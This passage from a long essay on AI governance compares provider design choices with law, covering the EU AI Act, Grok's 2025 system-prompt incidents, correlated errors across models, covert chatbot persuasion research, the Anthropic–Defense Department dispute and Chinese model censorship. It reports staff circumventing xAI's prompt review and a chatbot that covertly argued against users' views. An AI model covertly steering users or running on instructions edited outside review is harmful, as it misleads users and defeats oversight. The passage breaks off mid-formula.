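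The treaty binds states, not companies. Each country can choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies not acting for a public authority or to take other suitable measures. Countries need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security. They must report on their progress to a conference of the parties, but the conference can't fine a provider, inspect a model or order a government to comply. The treaty relies on national courts and regulators to enforce it, so it has the least effect in countries where they are weakest.

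UN bodies have even less power over providers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can assess evidence. The dialogue gives every country a place to speak, which has some value because a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. But neither body can make binding rules. The Security Council can impose obligations on states, but the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI providers, can each veto them.

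Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November 2026. An agreement would still need a way to check compliance, such as letting inspectors verify how much computing power a company uses for training, so that governments don't have to rely on each other's assurances.

### What only a law can do

Despite these failures, law can do something design can't: it can force a provider to reveal what it would prefer to keep private. OpenAI could choose whether to describe its failed GPT-4o tests, but keeping quiet about the RubyGems incident may have violated the AI Act. The AI Office also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, so it doesn't have to rely only on what the provider tells it.

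Law can also reach the organizations that use AI. The AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists tools for recruiting and managing workers among the high-risk uses. From December 2027, certain organizations will have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it, and send the results to a regulator. A model provider may never learn that an employer has used its system to dismiss someone, let alone give that person a hearing.

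Courts were examining human review of automated decisions before the AI Act existed. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and ordered the company to explain the decisions to the drivers. To enforce the law, the drivers needed a right to challenge the decisions and a court that could examine what the employees had actually done.

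Courts can also enforce the law against governments. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch state from using SyRI, a system that combined personal records from different agencies to flag people for possible welfare fraud. The judges found that the law authorizing SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because people could not find out how the system assessed them. The order bound the state regardless of who had written the software.

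## What happens when a design choice shared by millions goes wrong?

A hospital with one backup generator has a single point of failure, a component that disables everything depending on it if it fails. If the generator doesn't start during a power cut, the ventilators stop. A second generator helps because two machines with separate faults rarely fail at the same time. But if both are in the basement, one flood can disable them both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. In 2011 a tsunami flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and disabled nearly all its backup diesel generators, and three reactors melted down.

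When a provider gets a default wrong, users almost everywhere get the same fault at once, whereas a regulator's lack of staff leaves people in one country less protected. People who rely on a single chatbot have nothing to compare it with, and using several helps only if they don't share the same fault.

### Why software can fail suddenly

*Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) explains why software regulates people so effectively and why it can break without warning. Like Reidenberg, Grimmelmann emphasized that software applies its rules automatically, without waiting for a court. Once a rule is written, applying it to another million cases costs almost nothing. Software is also "plastic", so programmers can build almost any rule they can describe precisely. A speed bump, by contrast, works automatically but can't treat drivers differently according to their records.

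The same properties make failures worse. Typing one equals sign where a program needs two has opened many security holes in operating systems. Attackers can also automate their work. A computer can test a possible weakness in milliseconds, whereas learning whether a legal loophole works takes years. Nobody reviews a program's individual decisions. Grimmelmann contrasts this with the legal system, where judges, opposing lawyers, prosecutors and police can notice that a rule has produced an absurd result and intervene.

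Users may also miss a pattern of unfair treatment across many people, because each sees only what the software did in their own case.

Grimmelmann was writing about programs that follow exact rules. A language model uses something closer to judgment, so it can often handle a case that nobody foresaw, and one mistyped character in its instructions rarely breaks it. But engineers can't read a model's weights the way they read ordinary code, and a faulty model usually keeps producing fluent answers instead of crashing, which makes the fault harder to spot.

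He thought software could still regulate some activities well, such as online auctions, where the rules are simple and a failure does little lasting damage. After an outage of two hours or more, eBay extended the affected auctions by a day, and the goods were unharmed. Chatbots can do damage that is harder to undo. If a chatbot encourages someone to quit a job after a faulty update, the provider can't get the job back by restoring the old model.

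### Mistakes, unauthorized changes and owners' decisions

A bad design choice can reach users in at least three ways, and a check that stops one may do nothing about another.

| Failure | How it happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Staff follow the company's process but misjudge a change | Better tests before release |
| Unauthorized change | Someone alters the system without approval | Technical limits on who can edit it |
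| Owner's decision | The people in charge want the change | Pressure from outside the company |

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was a mistake. xAI's chatbot Grok provided examples of the other two in 2025.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. According to the xAI statement quoted by Gizmodo, the edit was an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that a baseball podcast got one of these replies after asking for a player's statistics, and that the behavior lasted a few hours.

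xAI reversed the edit. It said that the change had violated its policies and that someone had circumvented its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company did not name the person responsible, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. It promised extra checks on employees' edits and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on each change, as IT-Online reported.

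xAI had also blamed an unauthorized edit in February, The Decoder (2025) pointed out. That time, the prompt had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Staff had thus got around the review process twice in three months. The Decoder also reported that Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and that xAI had not clarified whether the May edit was the cause. Outsiders had no way to check.

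The July episode began with a deliberate change. Musk had complained that Grok repeated the views of mainstream media, and early that month xAI instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction the same day.

Four days later, xAI apologized and gave a different cause. It said an update to the code that feeds Grok its instructions had reactivated outdated ones for 16 hours. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist users. xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system. If this account is right, publishing the prompts in May had only partly worked, because outsiders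 could see the deliberate edit but not the faulty code behind the published prompt.

Another change that week was more clearly the owner's decision. A user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilization was, and it answered that misinformation was fueling polarization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. By the next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates. Stricter review of employees' edits would not have prevented this, because Musk ordered the change himself. Whichever answer is better, one person had changed how a chatbot used in many countries answered a contested political question.

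### Do several providers remove the danger?

Competition limited the reach of all these incidents to some extent. People using Claude or Gemini did not receive Grok's posts about Hitler or GPT-4o's flattery, and anyone who distrusted one chatbot could ask another. A mistake or an owner's decision at one company therefore doesn't have to affect everyone.

Separate companies can still share weaknesses. On November 18, 2025, an oversized file crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, and ChatGPT, Claude and X all became unavailable to many users. A shared flaw in the models' answers is harder to notice than an outage. All 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users' actions more often than people did, and one likely reason is that providers train their models on similar human preferences.

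Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that relying on one shared system can do harm even when nothing breaks. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates or use an algorithm that ranks them somewhat more accurately. The two firms' recruiters make independent mistakes, but firms that use the algorithm get the same list. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

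If two firms use the same hiring algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list. Its own recruiters would give it a fresh opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either is on average better than the second name on that same ranking. They also assume that a firm does better hiring after a less accurate rival, which more often leaves the best candidate behind. They prove that, under these assumptions, there is a level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, but together they would hire better people if neither used it.

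The proof starts from an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or with recruiters. If both firms use this algorithm, their combined result equals what a firm with recruiters would expect from hiring first, plus what it would expect from hiring second after a rival with the algorithm. If the rival used recruiters too, the expected result from hiring first would stay the same, but the expected result from hiring second would rise because the rival would be less accurate. Two firms with recruiters would therefore do better in total. A very slight improvement to the algorithm then makes it each firm's best choice, even though two firms with recruiters would still do better in total.

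The loss from sharing an algorithm may be small. It was about 4% in one example with three candidates and well under 1% in another with three firms, and in one standard model of ranking, sharing does no harm. A follow-up, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), put an upper limit on the possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

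Overall welfare, though, counts only the quality of the people hired and leaves out what happens to those whom every firm rejects. Someone misjudged by one recruiter can apply elsewhere, but that helps little if every employer's software makes the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model picked at random. With 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% doesn't measure injustice. But the result does show that applicants had far fewer independent chances than the number of firms suggested, even though each firm's model was picked at random.

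Kim and colleagues also compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that mistakes could become more similar as models improve.

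Research on newer models supports this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

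*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *correlation*) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

GPT, Claude and Grok shared so many errors that asking all three gave little more independent evidence than asking one. Smaller open-weight models shared far fewer errors with the leading models. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the panel's evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But weaker models also make more mistakes, and on the main test the larger panel's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The larger panel did better on a second set of questions, about safety.

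*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). Someone in Bogotá who checks a chatbot's advice by asking two others may get the same wrong answer from all three.

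Other evidence is less clear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from earlier research, and a surprising event can make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared confident errors on difficult science questions, but the result was based on only 12 questions that both got wrong and was not statistically significant. Flawed test questions can also make models seem to share a misconception.

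Having several providers protects people well against one company's bad edit, but much less well against errors from shared training data or methods.

### How much harm could a hidden bias do?

Grok's replies about South Africa were so out of place that users noticed within hours. A provider, or an employee with access, could instead make a chatbot slightly favor one side of an issue whenever it came up. Each answer might look reasonable on its own, and only someone who compared thousands of them would find the pattern.

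In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot in a study of 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic naturally arose. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

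This is reassuring, because most worries about AI persuasion rest on experiments that assign people to argue with a chatbot. In ordinary life, people can ignore or change the subject. Velez and colleagues conclude that such experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, although a well-hidden bias would leave little evidence.

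The experiment provides less evidence about longer exposure. If the effect grew steadily, a year might move opinion by six or seven points. If people tired of the arguments or forgot them, the effect might never exceed one point, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a trial of this size. An eight-week trial is too short to show which is more likely. Results for one economic policy may not apply to subjects people raise with chatbots more often, such as their health or relationships. The covert chatbot also argued against what people already thought, whereas a biased chatbot could encourage views they were inclined to hold.

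Even one point could matter in a close vote, since it would be ten million people in a population of a billion. But the 21-point effect is a poor guide to lasting influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that openly persuasive AI conversations moved people by 12.9 points at first but by only 1.9 points when researchers contacted them again in September 2026. If the effect of the open conversation in the eight-week trial faded as much, it would end up much closer to that of the covert chatbot.

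Secrecy removes one protection, because people can't discount an influence they don't know about. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested, by at least 2 points on each. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition of situational disempowerment, someone whose judgment shifts under a hidden influence has lost something even if the election result stays the same.

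A shared tendency in AI advice can also change people's behavior without changing their politics, and without anyone intending it. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026, *What Would Jeeves Do?*) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some to talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally advised cutting back, and this changed how people's inflation expectations affected both their planned and actual spending. Their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same.

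Spending less may be sensible advice for one household, but if a billion people received it in the same month, shops could lose customers and some of those people could lose their jobs. The experiment did not test this. Human financial advisers can also follow one another, but they don't all change their advice on the day a company updates a model.

### Quick repairs and copied laws

Defenders of central control can point out that it also speeds up repairs. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, and xAI reversed its May edit within hours. By contrast, the EU took eight months to amend the AI Act after the Commission proposed the changes, and nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies of a faulty open-weight model.

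A quick repair can sometimes help the people affected, too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. A simple instruction to give only accurate information, which a provider could put in its system prompt, made the chatbots much worse at promoting conspiracies.

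These repairs depend on someone noticing the fault and on the owner wanting to fix it. Musk, as the owner, saw his change to Grok's answer about Western civilization as a repair. Restoring a model also doesn't correct the false beliefs people formed while the faulty version was running. In the experiments, the researchers knew whom they had misled and could correct them. A provider would have to work out which users had received bad answers and then contact them.

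Laws can also fail in many places because governments copy each other's mistakes. One possible example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law that bans tools for breaking the digital locks on music, films and other works. Grimmelmann treats this law and similar ones in many other jurisdictions as an admission that the locks fail too badly to be trusted without legal backing. He adds that many authors think the American law does more harm than good. In 2001, for example, researchers who had found weaknesses in a music protection system withdrew a conference paper after the recording industry warned that they might be liable under the Act. The Act was meant to stop piracy, but it had discouraged people from reporting security flaws, and countries that adopted similar bans risked the same result.

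No one can repair all those laws at once. American officials didn't approve a broad exemption for good-faith security research until 2015, and it didn't protect researchers from other countries' versions of the law. A government that accepted such a ban in a trade agreement may also need its partners' consent to drop it. But a fault in a copied law takes years to spread, and the law affects people only when someone invokes it. Meanwhile, a prosecutor can decline to bring a case, a judge can read the ban narrowly, and one country's legislature can fix its own version without waiting for the rest.

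## Who can make a provider change its design?

When a provider's owner wants a design choice, as Elon Musk did with Grok's answers, only someone outside the company can stop it. The outsider with the most power is usually the home state, the state where the provider is based. Even if a chatbot answers people in more than a hundred countries, the people who decide how it answers mostly work under that one government. The home state's courts can give orders to the company's managers, its officials can seize the company's assets, and its agencies may be large customers.

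OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware. In October 2025, the attorneys general of those two states let the company restructure after it made several commitments, including that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt the release of a model. If the committee halts a release, people in Brazil and Japan will not get the model either, although their governments had no part in the deal.

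A home state's demands don't always affect what the provider offers in other countries. As with foreign laws, much depends on whether the provider can meet the demands in a separate version.

### The American government as a customer

The US Constitution's First Amendment protects free speech, so the government would struggle to dictate the views that privately sold chatbots express. It has more freedom over what it buys itself. On July 23, 2025, President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* directed federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of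 an ideology to keep out, and cites as a problem a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images.

The order describes the government as "hesitant to regulate" models sold to private customers. But Trump encouraged all American companies to reject "woke" models and claimed that other countries did not want them either, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

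Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) followed in December with detailed guidance. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures, and Vought also asked them to bring existing contracts into line, as GovExec (2025) reported. By May, the Department of Energy (2026) described the principles as mandatory in all new orders for language models. A supplier that breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem must pay for removing its model.

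Complying may be easy, though. The order lets suppliers meet the neutrality principle's openness requirement by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results, and OpenAI already publishes its Model Spec. A provider could also write a system prompt for federal agencies without changing the chatbot for anyone else. If it had to retrain the model to satisfy an agency, it would be more likely to sell the retrained model everywhere, and it would not have to tell foreign users why their answers had changed.

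Those answers could change again after an American election. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* contrasts the order with President Biden's policy, which emphasized protecting people from discrimination by AI. A provider that adjusted its general model to suit each administration would pass American politics on to people who can't vote in the United States.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, considered a much stronger demand in March 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's own policies. To comply with the second provision, many providers would have had to change their filters or training for federal users. The GSA dropped both provisions in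 June, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The revised clause covers only features that the supplier already sells commercially.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made the same demand of Anthropic and did not back down. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they could use Claude Gov, a separate line of models. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public terms and allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits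 existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use.

In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

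On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

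Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic estimated that these measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut the estimate.

Anthropic sued in two courts under two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The department had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, then dropped that claim and argued that the company might supply a sabotaged update. Lin found no real basis for this fear. The day after the department completed the designation, one of its senior officials wrote to Anthropic that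 the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from defense work. The majority held that the defense department had reasonably feared that the company might "manipulate Claude's design" to prevent uses the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

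The appeals judges disagreed over the definition of a supply chain risk. The law describes it in terms of acts such as sabotaging a system or manipulating it to "deny" its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile acts. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillful control and "deny" to mean declining to allow, so the company's motives were irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, objected that any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable would now count as a risk.

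On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

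If the ruling stands, it will discourage the most dependable kind of safeguard, which is training a model to refuse. Such a model may prevent a prohibited use, whereas a limit in a contract does nothing if the customer ignores it. But training a model to refuse is also closer to what the majority feared. The limit on lethal autonomous warfare is also relevant to gradual disempowerment, because human soldiers can refuse orders.

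The dispute did not change the Claude that people in other countries use, though a company that could lose billions has reason to consider the US government's reaction when it designs its general product. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance did not protect people in those countries, because it covered only Americans.

### What Chinese models carry abroad

China regulates the content of chatbots' answers directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The measures forbid content that incites the overthrow of the political system or harms the country's image. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment.

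A 2024 technical standard set numerical tests for these duties. Providers had to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of those that testers drew from it. A second bank of at least 500 questions covered subjects that the model should be able to discuss, including China's political system and history. The model could refuse no more than 5% of these, so a provider couldn't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

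China's Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company could legally train an uncensored model for foreigners. But training one model for all markets saves money. That saving helps explain the Brussels effect, and it can spread Chinese rules as well as European ones.

For the Wired article *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (2025), the journalist Zeyi Yang tested R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in DeepSeek's own app, on another company's servers and on a personal computer. In the app, R1 sometimes began to answer a sensitive question before a filter erased the text. Running the model elsewhere removed that filter, but some answers still followed the Chinese government's line because of how DeepSeek had trained it.

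Larger tests also found a difference between Chinese and American models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from both countries. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3% of the time. A smaller gap remained in English. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The center works for a rival government, so its choice of narratives deserves some caution, but its result is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

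When a model refuses to answer, users at least know that something is missing. If it answers but leaves out a massacre without saying so, they can end up with a false belief, which is a form of situational disempowerment.

People with the skill and money can undo some of this training. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on about 40,000 prompts related to censored topics and published the result. China's government has little control over a foreign developer who wants to remove its rules, but it can still influence the many who don't think to check for them. For example, a company in Jakarta that picks a Chinese model for its homework app because the model is cheap may be passing those rules on to schoolchildren.

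### Two lawsuits over the pace of development

Private groups can also sue a provider in its home state to try to change what it builds. In the fall of 2026, one group sued American providers for allegedly agreeing to slow down, and another sued them for not stopping.

The first case began on September 18, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Making similar public statements is not enough to violate that law, so the subscribers will have to show that the companies actually agreed.

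The case also bears on whether providers may adopt a safeguard together. If all the large providers agreed to remove flattery at the same time, none would lose customers to the others, but a court might treat that as an agreement not to compete.

Courts may strike down such an agreement even if the providers mean well. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the court held that competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Courts are usually more lenient toward shared technical standards, so providers would take less risk by agreeing on how to test for sycophancy than by agreeing on when to release their next models.

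Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring the same safeguard of every provider would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the state rather than making a deal with one another.

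On November 12, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

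A court with authority over a company can order it to stop doing something anywhere, so a victory in San Francisco could keep new models from users worldwide. That would be an extraordinary use of a state consumer law, the companies would certainly appeal, and Chinese providers could carry on. Still, no court in Kenya or India could issue an order with a comparable effect, even though people there may have as much to gain or lose.

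### Cutting off countries and customers

A provider can also stop serving someone altogether. Its home state may require this, but companies have done it voluntarily and even in response to another jurisdiction's law.

| Year | Company | Whom it cut off | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI | Developers in China and other unsupported places | Company policy |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Firms majority-owned from unsupported places such as China | Company policy, citing security |
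| 2025 | Microsoft | Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner | EU sanctions |
| 2025 | Microsoft | A unit of Israel's defense ministry, from some services | Breach of terms against mass surveillance |

In July 2025, Microsoft, an American company, cut off the Indian company Nayara's access to its email and other tools because the EU had sanctioned Nayara over its Russian part-owner, Rosneft. India had not joined those sanctions, and Nayara had paid for its licenses. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

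The Israeli case shows that the same power can protect people. The Guardian had reported that a military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. The Palestinians being recorded had no vote in Israel or the United States and little chance of stopping the surveillance themselves. Microsoft's decision may not have ended the surveillance, because the unit reportedly planned to move the data to another company.

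Some governments and institutions have looked for alternatives. Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open-weight model with documented training data, in September 2025. South Korea chose five teams that year to develop national models. The International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. The decision came after the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, who reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court.

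No foreign provider can switch off a model that runs on a country's own computers. But Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, on chips from the American company Nvidia, and the United States controls exports of advanced chips. A country that adopts a Chinese open-weight model instead of training its own may also get the limits that the developer trained into the model.

The American government wants other countries to use more American AI. On the day Trump signed the neutrality order, he created a program to export complete packages of AI technology, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*. Countries that join could get better systems than they could build themselves, but a later administration could threaten to withhold them.

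### Who should decide?

In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had created the early chatbot ELIZA, called the programmer "a creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver". Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, thinks this was true until recently, when programmers began to hand some of their authority to AI agents. Most people who use a chatbot today use one whose rules are set by a foreign company under a foreign government, and they have no vote in either.

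Users may also be unable to challenge a provider's design choices in court. *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gmeiner, 2026) examines what happens when an American provider voluntarily applies the EU's AI Act to its users in the United States. If Congress passed some of the same rules, Americans could challenge them under the First Amendment. But the First Amendment restricts only the government, so they can't use it against a company that adopts the rules by choice. Gmeiner concludes that only Congress could resolve the conflict.

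This argument assumes that providers apply the Act's rules worldwide, and there is little evidence so far that they do. It also applies if a provider changes its general model to please American officials. A user in Ghana could not bring a First Amendment claim against the provider either, and would have no vote for the Congress that might intervene. Anthropic could ask a judge to protect its own freedom of speech, but its users abroad had no comparable right to a particular kind of Claude.

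Defenders of provider discretion argue that the company knows best what its model can safely do. Amodei made this case to the Defense Department, saying the proposed limits reflected a judgment about Claude's failures, not about military operations. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, wants companies to remain free to set their own terms of sale. Employees of OpenAI and Google and a group of retired senior officers also filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A company that can refuse its government may also protect citizens when legislation lags behind the technology.

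The case for public control is that elected officials, unlike company executives, answer to voters. Trump insisted that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces too much uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Public Citizen and its fellow plaintiffs have very different politics, but they also want a public institution to overrule the companies.

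Public control has the stronger claim when a government is deciding how it will use AI itself. Amodei conceded that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Thayer accepts that a supplier may walk away, and Lin held that the government may do the same, so the two sides could have parted in February without a blacklist. Punishing a supplier that declines goes further, because it puts pressure on the company over everything else it makes.

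A government has a much weaker claim to set a chatbot's design for users in other countries. An American president answers to American voters, and China's government does not face competitive elections. If either could dictate the design of a chatbot with a billion users, it would gain influence over people to whom it is not accountable. A company that sets the design alone is not accountable to them either, although its foreign customers can at least stop using the product.

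Providers could give those customers more say. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec and made some changes. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. Foreign governments have more influence when they can threaten to close a market that the provider wants to keep, as Italy did in 2023, but a small country acting alone rarely has such a market.

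## How do the two levers compare on the same numbers?

A provider's design choice usually takes effect sooner and covers more people than a law, but a law is usually harder to reverse. A simple calculation shows how these differences trade off for a harm that both levers can reduce, such as chatbots flattering users into false beliefs. Every input is illustrative, so the results can show which quantities matter most, but not how much good a real measure would do.

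The benefit of a measure is:

share of the world's users covered × cut in harm × expected years in force

A result of 1 equals removing the harm completely, for every user in the world, for one year.

The last term depends on the horizon *T* (how many years ahead the calculation looks), the delay *t* before the measure starts, and λ, the yearly rate at which providers or governments reverse such measures. If λ stays constant, the chance that a measure is still in force *s* years after it starts is *e*<sup>−λ*s*</sup>. Adding up this chance over the remaining *T* − *t* years gives:

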